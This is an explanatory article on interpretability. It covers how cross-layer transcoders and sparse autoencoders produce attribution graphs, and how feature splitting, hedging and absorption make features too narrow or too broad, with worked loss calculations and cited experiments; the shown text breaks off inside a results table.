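# Transcoder Features That Are Too Fine or Too Coarse: Feature Splitting and Absorption in Circuit Tracing

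## How transcoders turn a model's computation into a graph of features

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's computations in terms a person can follow. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Anthropic's researchers still work this way. In May 2026, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) described assembling graphs of features as part of their routine.

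The method produces a graph for one prompt. Most of its nodes are "features", learned units that ideally each respond to one recognisable kind of text. The graph is only as useful as its features, which are often narrower or broader than what an analyst wants to explain.

### Neurons, concepts and features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer adds to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each position. The model uses the last vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

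Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for explaining a model's computation. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the model's activations to try to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per active feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe the aim as breaking the activation space into directions that humans can interpret. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and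 the number of features is the dictionary size, or width. The average number of features active on a token is called L0.

A concept is something the model represents, such as "this word starts with S". A feature is one unit of a trained dictionary, and it may not match a concept. The match can be loose even in graphs that Ameisen and colleagues chose to publish. For example, one feature in their group for "Michael Jordan" fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

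### From autoencoder to transcoder

An SAE describes the model's state at one point but not how the model got from one state to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this is a serious obstacle to tracing circuits. Suppose we have one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and we want to know how an early feature affects a late one. The effect runs through the neurons in between. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the size of the effect changes with every input. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives the later feature, but not whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether the Polish feature can fire without the later one firing.

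A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. It receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between MLP(x) and TC(x), plus a penalty on the total feature activation. An SAE's loss would compare the output with x itself. Since the transcoder imitates the layer's input-output function, it can stand in for the layer, and the awkward neurons drop out of the calculation. The direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same token then becomes a product of two numbers:

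contribution = (activation of the early feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is a property of the trained weights and holds for every input.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of the small open model Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and judged them without knowing which dictionary each came from, finding a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. This difference is too small to show that transcoder features are more readable, but the result suggests that using transcoders instead of SAEs sacrifices little readability.

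### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues trained a variant that covers the whole model at once, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature belongs to a layer ℓ and reads from the residual stream there. It writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

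where JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

All layers train together on a loss with two parts. With y(ℓ) for the true MLP output, the first part is the squared error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers. It rewards accuracy and nothing else. The second is a sparsity penalty, summed over every feature i in every layer:

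λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

A feature that stays at zero adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. The tanh curve rises and then flattens out, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more than a moderately active one, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The penalty includes the decoder norm ‖W_dec,i‖ because, without it, training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, and c sets how quickly the curve flattens.

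Training favours a set of features that gives a good reconstruction with few of them active. Neither part of the loss depends on what the features mean, so a feature need not be as general as the concept a person has in mind.

The team trained CLTs of several sizes on two models. On an 18-layer research model ("18L"), the dictionaries ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features in total, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku from 300,000 to 30 million. The largest 18L dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token; the largest Haiku dictionary had an error of 21.7% with 235 active. The team kept the sparsity penalty constant on 18L, but raised it for larger dictionaries on Haiku because the number of active features per token (L0) would otherwise have grown. They also trained larger dictionaries for more steps. Small and large Haiku dictionaries therefore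 differ in sparsity penalty and training length as well as width, which complicates comparisons across sizes.

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer learns a new copy of the feature every time. Letting features write across layers reduces this duplication. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features of the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also hide steps the model really takes.

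### From transcoder to attribution graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy of the original. With the largest 18L dictionary, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded tokens the model found easy. To study a single prompt, the team therefore builds a "local" replacement model with two corrections. It adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and token position. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model ran on that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but it may do so by a different mechanism.

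The attribution graph is a map of this local model. As *Circuit Tracing* defines it, there are four types of node:

- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, and at most ten);
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at each token position;
- embedding nodes, for the tokens of the prompt;
- error nodes, for the part of each MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct.

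Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They influence the rest of the graph, but nobody can trace them further back or say what they mean.

An edge runs from a source node s to a later target t. For a feature source its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The first factor is the source's activation on this prompt. The second, the connecting weight, is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the vectors that the source's decoder writes at each layer before the target, after they have been carried along every linear route to the target. These routes run up the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads from one position to another. A source with activation 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Because the nonlinearities are frozen or bridged, these contributions add, and the sum of all edges into a feature is the value that JumpReLU compares with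 its threshold.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows which information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that attention picked out this word because "Aunt" came before it.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its square gives the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and the sum over every length is

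B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm uses B to calculate each node's total influence on the output nodes, weighting each output node by its probability. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their cumulative share reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default. A similar pass over the remaining edges keeps about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in five hundred edges.

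The authors say they picked these thresholds by hand, and the choice changes how many nodes stay in the graph. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 236 nodes, the default leaves 55, and 0.7 leaves 27. The ranking also treats every feature separately, so if several features share one role, each is ranked only by its own portion of the influence.

### Reading a finished graph

In the paper's introductory example, the 18L model reads an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and continues with "DAG" at a probability of 0.992. Three main paths lead to that answer. Features for the word "Digital" feed features labelled "say D_", which promote an acronym with D in the first open place. "Analytics" likewise feeds "say _A", and "Group" feeds "say _G". Further up, the graph has features for "say DA_" and then for "say DAG", which raises the logit of the token "DAG".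 The graph also has features for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start. Each label covers a "supernode", a group of similar features that the researchers put together by hand. In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

So the graph suggests that the model picks out a letter from each word and assembles the letters in stages. The individual edges are messier. One of the "say DA_" features gets its largest input (0.098) from a "digital" feature, its second largest (0.083) from a feature for "analyses", and its third largest (0.071) from an error node.

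To test the claim, the researchers intervened in the original model, flipping the activations of a group of features to their negatives. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the matching letter features, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Some of this agreement is expected because, with attention frozen, the weights that define an edge almost determine the direct effect of one feature on the next. The real test is therefore the indirect effects, two or more steps away.

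Wider checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when the team perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the two diverged over successive layers, slightly more so with the largest dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

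One reason for the shortfall is that features may be too specific or too general for the question asked. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations, citing both features that are too narrow and general features with gaps where narrower ones have taken over. They also report that features tend to become less general as the dictionary grows. A smaller dictionary may help but captures less of the computation. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the researchers "don't have much control over exactly the level of abstraction" of their features. The only fault it names is excessive specificity, as with a feature for law and government in Texas that appeared in a graph about the state's capital.

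## How dictionary size makes features narrower or broader

Larger dictionaries trained on the same model tend to replace each general feature with several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training SAEs of increasing size on a one-layer language model. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, another fired mainly on digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected the model to make.

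The narrow features differ in both what triggers them and what effects they have. The smallest of the three dictionaries had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had a version for machine learning text that raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

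Features can split because splitting lowers the training loss. A base64 token of the kind above is either letters or digits, so a letter feature and a digit feature rarely fire together. If they replace one general feature, the number of active features per token stays at about one and the sparsity penalty hardly changes. The reconstruction improves because each narrow feature has a decoder direction fitted to its own cases. The split needs only one more dictionary entry, and a larger dictionary has room for it.

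Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary gives a less specific version of that set. On that view, the choice of size matters less than it might seem to, because even a small dictionary offers a "summary" of the model. They also noticed that features can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement doesn't form a simple tree.

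### The "during" test

Splitting becomes a problem in circuit tracing when an analyst wants a general feature and can't find one. Many published graphs contain "say X" features, such as "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features appeared to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

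This example covers one word and twelve prompts, and the team gives no figures for the trend with dictionary size. It also doesn't show that the features are wrong, since there may be several reasons to write "during" and each feature may track one of them. But someone asking how the model chose the word usually wants a broader explanation that groups those reasons together.

A feature's label can hide how narrow the feature is. Ameisen and colleagues think human descriptions of features are typically much too coarse to account for when the features fire. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every two-digit sum, they found that a feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A feature labeled "say 'during'" may likewise be narrower than its label.

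### What a smaller dictionary gives up

A smaller dictionary might reduce feature splitting, but nearly every measure improved as Anthropic's dictionaries grew from 300,000 features into the millions. On 18L, reconstruction error fell at a roughly constant L0, and on Haiku, error and L0 both fell. Two interpretability scores, both computed with a language model, rose with dictionary size on both models. In the graphs, more of the influence on the output also came from features and less from error nodes, though with diminishing returns.

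Error nodes take the place of missing features in the graph, and they can hide the explanation for a model's behavior. In one example, Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from. A smaller dictionary would leave more of the model's activity in error nodes.

The interpretability scores are weaker evidence for large dictionaries than the reconstruction error is. Narrow features may be easier to describe than broad ones, in which case splitting alone would raise the scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random starting values, which scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The survey also covers SAEBench, a benchmark of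 more than 200 SAEs. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but it worsened absorption (the gaps in general features) for all but one.

The largest dictionaries were also slightly less faithful to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, and their errors in the size of the changes grew faster over many layers. This loss is small compared with the gain in reconstruction.

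### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A small dictionary may not give a clean summary either. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features for the concepts in its data mixes correlated concepts together, a problem they call feature hedging.

Their simplest case has one feature and two concepts, a parent and a child that never appears without it. The parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and each concept is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the other. Suppose the feature points exactly along the parent. It reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child entirely, for an average squared error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Now tilt it, so that it has a component of 0.96 along the parent and 0.29 along the child. The error rises from 0 to 0.084 when the parent is alone and falls from 1 to 0.445 when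 both are present:

0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 ≈ 0.070

Training favors the tilted feature, although it represents neither concept cleanly. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child appears only when the feature is already firing, so mixing in the child doesn't make the feature fire more often. If the concepts are merely correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they tend not to occur together, the feature picks up a negative component of the concept that has no feature of its own, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference.

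To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old feature had been carrying part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should shift along the new feature's direction. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found much more hedging in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, though some remained even at 65,536. In one case they added a single feature, which came to track style sheets (CSS) in web pages. The old feature that shifted most along the new direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

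These experiments covered only SAEs, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Transcoders also train on squared reconstruction error, so the same incentive to hedge should apply. The smallest 18L dictionary has roughly 18,000 features per layer, which is within the range where the SAEs still hedged. A hedged feature would produce misleading edges in an attribution graph, because its decoder vector would pass on some of the second concept's effect whenever the feature fired, whether or not that concept was present.

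### When a shared direction is cheaper

Width isn't the only thing that sets a feature's level. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when the sparsity penalty makes it cheaper to represent a family of concepts by one shared direction. Take fruit as the parent, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child has the direction

u_i = v + α·r_i

where v is the part all the children share and r_i is the child's own part. Both have length 1, the r_i are at right angles to v and to each other, and α sets how distinctive the children are. If k children are active at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their own parts. Let λ be the price of each active feature. The two ways of representing the family then cost

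- separate child features: λk, with no reconstruction error;
- one shared feature: λ + α²k, since it misses every child's own part.

The shared feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children the threshold is 2α², and with five it is 1.25α². With only one, the loss is λ for separate features and λ + α² for the shared feature, so separate features are better for any λ. This is true of the base64 example, where the narrow features are active one at a time. Concepts that appear one at a time should therefore split if the dictionary has room, while related concepts that often appear together may merge if the penalty is high.

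The formula doesn't include dictionary size. In the Haiku experiments, Anthropic raised the sparsity penalty along with the size, and by this calculation the higher penalty should have favoured shared directions. If features became narrower anyway, the extra width or the longer training presumably outweighed the effect of the higher penalty.

"Absorption" has two meanings here. Zhang and colleagues use it for children collapsing into a shared parent direction. In *A is for Absorption*, the 2024 paper that introduced the term, it means that the parent's feature doesn't activate where a child's feature has taken over the parent's direction. An appendix to *HiPACE* distinguishes the two meanings and acknowledges that the threshold doesn't predict the 2024 kind.

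It is less clear how well the threshold describes trained dictionaries. On synthetic data, a direct comparison of costs matched the formula in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on such data switched about where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings. The team then preregistered a test on a real model, Pythia-160m, but the correlation had the opposite sign to the prediction (+0.41, where they required −0.6 or below). They traced this to a bias from family size and developed a different measure, which compares how closely decoder directions match the parent and its children. On held-out word families, this measure gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers, both in the predicted direction. The team did not test any transcoders.

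Training may also fail to find the solution with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known concepts. In most settings, these included parent and child pairs that should merge in theory. None of the SAEs merged a pair, and none recovered the full set of concepts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with features that mostly resembled no single concept and fired ten or more times too often. The study used a basic SAE design and unusually dense data, so its results may have little bearing on Anthropic's dictionaries. They do show that training can produce different features from those predicted by calculating which solution has the lowest loss.

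### Two ways splitting distorts a graph

Splitting does different damage depending on whether the narrow features fire together on one prompt or separately on different prompts.

When features split from the same concept fire together, pruning can remove that concept even if it matters. In this invented example, five concepts, A to E, account for all the influence on the output, and pruning keeps nodes up to the default running total of 0.8. In the left half, each concept has one feature. In the right half, a larger dictionary has split C into five features with an influence of 0.04 each.

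| Rank | One feature each | Running total | C split into five | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0.35 | 0.35 | A: 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | B: 0.25 | 0.60 | B: 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | C: 0.20 | 0.80 | D: 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | D: 0.10 | 0.90 | E: 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | E: 0.10 | 1.00 | C1: 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 6–9 | | | C2 to C5: 0.04 each | 0.88 to 1.00 |

The pruned graph on the left keeps A, B and C. The one on the right keeps A, B, D and E but drops C, even though C's total influence is still twice that of D or E. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would bring back only three of C's five pieces, along with any clutter a real graph has at that level.

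Roles in real graphs differ in how many features they have. In Anthropic's "DAG" example, the "say D_" group contains six features and the "say _A" group contains one. This puts the "say D_" role at a disadvantage unrelated to its importance.

When the narrow features fire on different prompts, as in the "during" test, splitting distorts comparisons between graphs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five features in a family all do the same job. One prompt activates features 1, 2 and 3, and another activates 3, 4 and 5. The two graphs share only one of the five features, an overlap of 20%, but the overlap would be 100% if the family were counted as a single feature. An analyst who compares the individual features might conclude that the model handles the prompts differently.

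Other units of analysis show a similar pattern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that, across inputs for the same task, circuits built from whole model components mostly reuse the same parts, while those built from single neurons mostly don't. Neurons aren't transcoder features, though, and low overlap can have other causes, such as the choice of attribution method. In the same study, two attribution methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23.

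Graphs for the same concept can still overlap when features split. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment on 100 prompts. The peripheral features varied between graphs, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests that the graphs share a core, but a random feature is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show how much of each graph belongs to that core.

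### Grouping features by hand

Anthropic deals with this in its published graphs by manually grouping related features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Elsewhere they group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

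The edge from a source group s to a target group t is a weighted average over the target's features:

edge(s→t) = Σ_n [ext(n) × Σ_m A′(n, m)] / Σ_n ext(n)

Here n runs over the features in the target group and m over those in the source group. A′(n, m) is the share of n's input that comes from m, after rescaling each node's inputs to sum to 1. The weight ext(n), which the paper writes as "frac_external", is the fraction of n's input that comes from outside its own group.

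Suppose a target group has two features. The first gets 90% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from the "Digital" features. The second gets only 30% from outside, including 15% from "Digital", and the rest comes from the first feature. The edge is

(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15) / (0.9 + 0.3) ≈ 0.49

A plain average would give 0.375. The weighting gives more influence to the feature through which information enters the group, which makes sense if the second feature mostly repeats the first. It also hides the step between the two features.

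Supernodes can make prompts comparable again if the analyst groups features consistently. They help less with pruning, because analysts build them from the pruned graph, where some pieces may already be missing.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand is laborious and probably loses information. Manual grouping also makes it hard to study how a mechanism generalises, because different features from a group may be active on each prompt, and someone has to decide each time which ones belong. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups are, so readers have to judge that themselves.

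Interventions only loosely test whether grouped features play the same role, because the researchers usually change a whole group at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. A successful test shows that the group matters, but not that every feature in it does the same thing. The researchers suspect that broad labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" combine features with specialised roles at different depths of the model.

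## How a narrow feature takes over the work of a general one

When a general feature splits, an analyst can often reassemble it by grouping the pieces. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and seems to match its label. The general feature fails to activate only on inputs where a narrower feature has taken over its direction.

The standard example comes from spelling and uses two concepts, "starts with S" and the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. A clean dictionary would have a feature for each, and both would fire on "short". An SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "starts with S" direction into the decoder of the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general feature now means "starts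 with S, unless the word is 'short'". An analyst who looks only at the words on which it fires won't see the exception.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let f1 be the parent's direction and f2 the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

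- the general feature has encoder f1 − δf2 and decoder f1;
- the narrow feature has encoder f2 and decoder f2 + δf1.

If only the parent is present, the input is f1. The general feature has an activation of 1, the narrow one stays at 0, and the output is f1. If both concepts are present, the general feature's activation drops to 1 − δ and the narrow feature's is 1. The output is

(1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

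So the reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sparsity cost is not the same. The proof uses the sum of the activations as the penalty, which is 1 for the parent alone and 2 − δ for both. If p10 is the probability of the parent alone and p11 the probability of both, the expected cost is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

If the parent concept appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The reduction, p11·δ, is largest for common children, so a general feature should tend to stop firing on its most common examples, provided that these have features of their own.

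The proof compares solutions within one family. It doesn't show that training will reach the one with the lowest loss, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data.

### Four concepts and partial absorption

Their toy data contained four concepts with directions at right angles, one appearing on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the concepts appeared independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts (the child) appear only alongside the common one (the parent), still on 5% of inputs. The SAE learned full absorption. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder of the child's feature combined both directions. The other two features still matched their own concepts.

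This SAE had one feature for every concept, so absorption doesn't depend on a shortage of features, as hedging does.

Full absorption works less well if the concepts vary in strength, because a single feature can't adjust two strengths separately. Varying the parent concept's strength slightly produced partial absorption, in which the parent feature fires weakly as a correction. With both concepts at strength 1, the child feature had an activation of 1.27 and the parent feature only 0.22. The parent feature's activation fell to 0.12 when the parent concept's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75.

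These figures fit the proof's formulas if δ is about 0.78. The general feature's activation is then 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 in one case and 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the other. The child feature's activation of 1.27 is the length of its combined direction, √(1 + 0.78²), as expected if the SAE keeps its decoder vectors at length 1.

The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. In another run, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent's feature still fired at only 0.67. When the child appeared alone, its feature fired at 0.95 and still added some of the parent's direction to the reconstruction (about 0.3, by the same formulas).

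Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits how many features can be active across a batch of inputs instead of using a sparsity penalty. Absorption lets another feature be active within that limit, which improves the reconstruction.

### The same calculation for a transcoder

The argument carries over to transcoders if the decoders use the MLP's responses to f1 and f2 in place of f1 and f2 themselves. Call these output directions g1 and g2. The encoders stay as they were, and the decoders become g1 and g2 + δg1. On an input with both concepts, the output is

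(1 − δ)g1 + (g2 + δg1) = g1 + g2

This is correct for every δ as long as the MLP's response to both concepts together is the sum of its responses to each. If the MLP treats "short" differently from other S-words, a gap in the general feature may be accurate.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the sum of activations with its tanh penalty, which also counts the length of the decoder vectors. Suppose g1 and g2, taken across all the layers they write to, have length 1 and are at right angles. The penalty on "short", leaving out the constant λ, is

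tanh(c(1 − δ)) + tanh(c·√(1 + δ²))

The penalty equals 2·tanh(c) without absorption and tanh(√2·c) with full absorption, which is smaller for every positive c. It keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1, but very unevenly. The table sets c = 4, the value that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses for transcoders with this kind of penalty.

| δ | Sum of activations (SAE proof) | Tanh penalty, c = 4 |
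|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full absorption halves both penalties. But with tanh, almost all of the reduction comes when absorption is nearly complete, so the penalty would do little to push a transcoder that had already separated the two concepts toward absorption. How often training produces absorption can't be calculated this way and has to be measured.

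### "Short" in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with that letter from other words. They compared each probe with the SAE feature that matched it most closely.

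No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter features were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. SAEs with a higher L0 missed fewer words but had more false alarms.

In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

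Feature 1085 added a similar amount of the S direction on "short" as feature 6510 did on other S-words. Its decoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of 6510's, so it didn't look like a letter feature. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 did on the other words, which made up the difference.

To test whether the model used that contribution, the researchers set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Removing 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5. When they repeated the test after deleting the S direction from 1085's decoder, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the S component of the "short" feature, not on something else the feature represents.

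### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, the researchers first had to distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting. In one layer 0 SAE, for example, "starts with L" was split between a feature for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". They considered this split harmless because both features are easy to identify.

K-sparse probing detected splits by training a classifier on only the k most useful features. An extra feature counted as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

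They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's split features were silent. A word counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest ablation effect pointed at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and led the next feature by at least 1.0. The absorption rate for a letter is

absorbed words / words with that initial that the probe identifies

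Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Jakub Dvořák's self-published analysis, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reproduced the L0 trend at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

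The effect of width makes sense because each additional narrow feature can keep a general one from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it also gives an analyst more active features to interpret.

Chanin and colleagues think their metric underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so removing features at the word itself has little effect.

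*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ablation test with a projection. Its score measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from features other than the main ones. The score works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the contribution from those other features.

The difference between the projection and ablation metrics may matter outside spelling. Dvořák applied both to the concept "is capitalized". By the projection metric, 12% of 130 words showed absorption, against 3% for random directions. By the ablation metric, none did, in tests of 727 words on Gemma-2-2B and 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, although the larger model did the task with 91% accuracy. The projection metric may therefore count overlaps that have no effect on the model's answer. The test covered only one concept,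 the effect was small, and the uncertainty ranges for the 12% and the 3% slightly overlap. These results cast little doubt on the spelling result, where ablation confirmed the absorption.

Nobody seems to have checked how stable the benchmark's absorption score is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's other metrics and found most too noisy to tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin left out absorption because that score diagnoses one specific fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

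### Absorption in transcoders

The main direct comparison of absorption in SAEs and transcoders is by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They ran the SAEBench first-letter test on SAEs and transcoders trained on the MLP layers of three small models. Some of the transcoders were "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. Paulo et al. concluded that absorption was similar in both but that the results were noisy.

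Averaging their scores over layers gives the following, where lower is better:

| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 30.0 | not tested | 31.4 |
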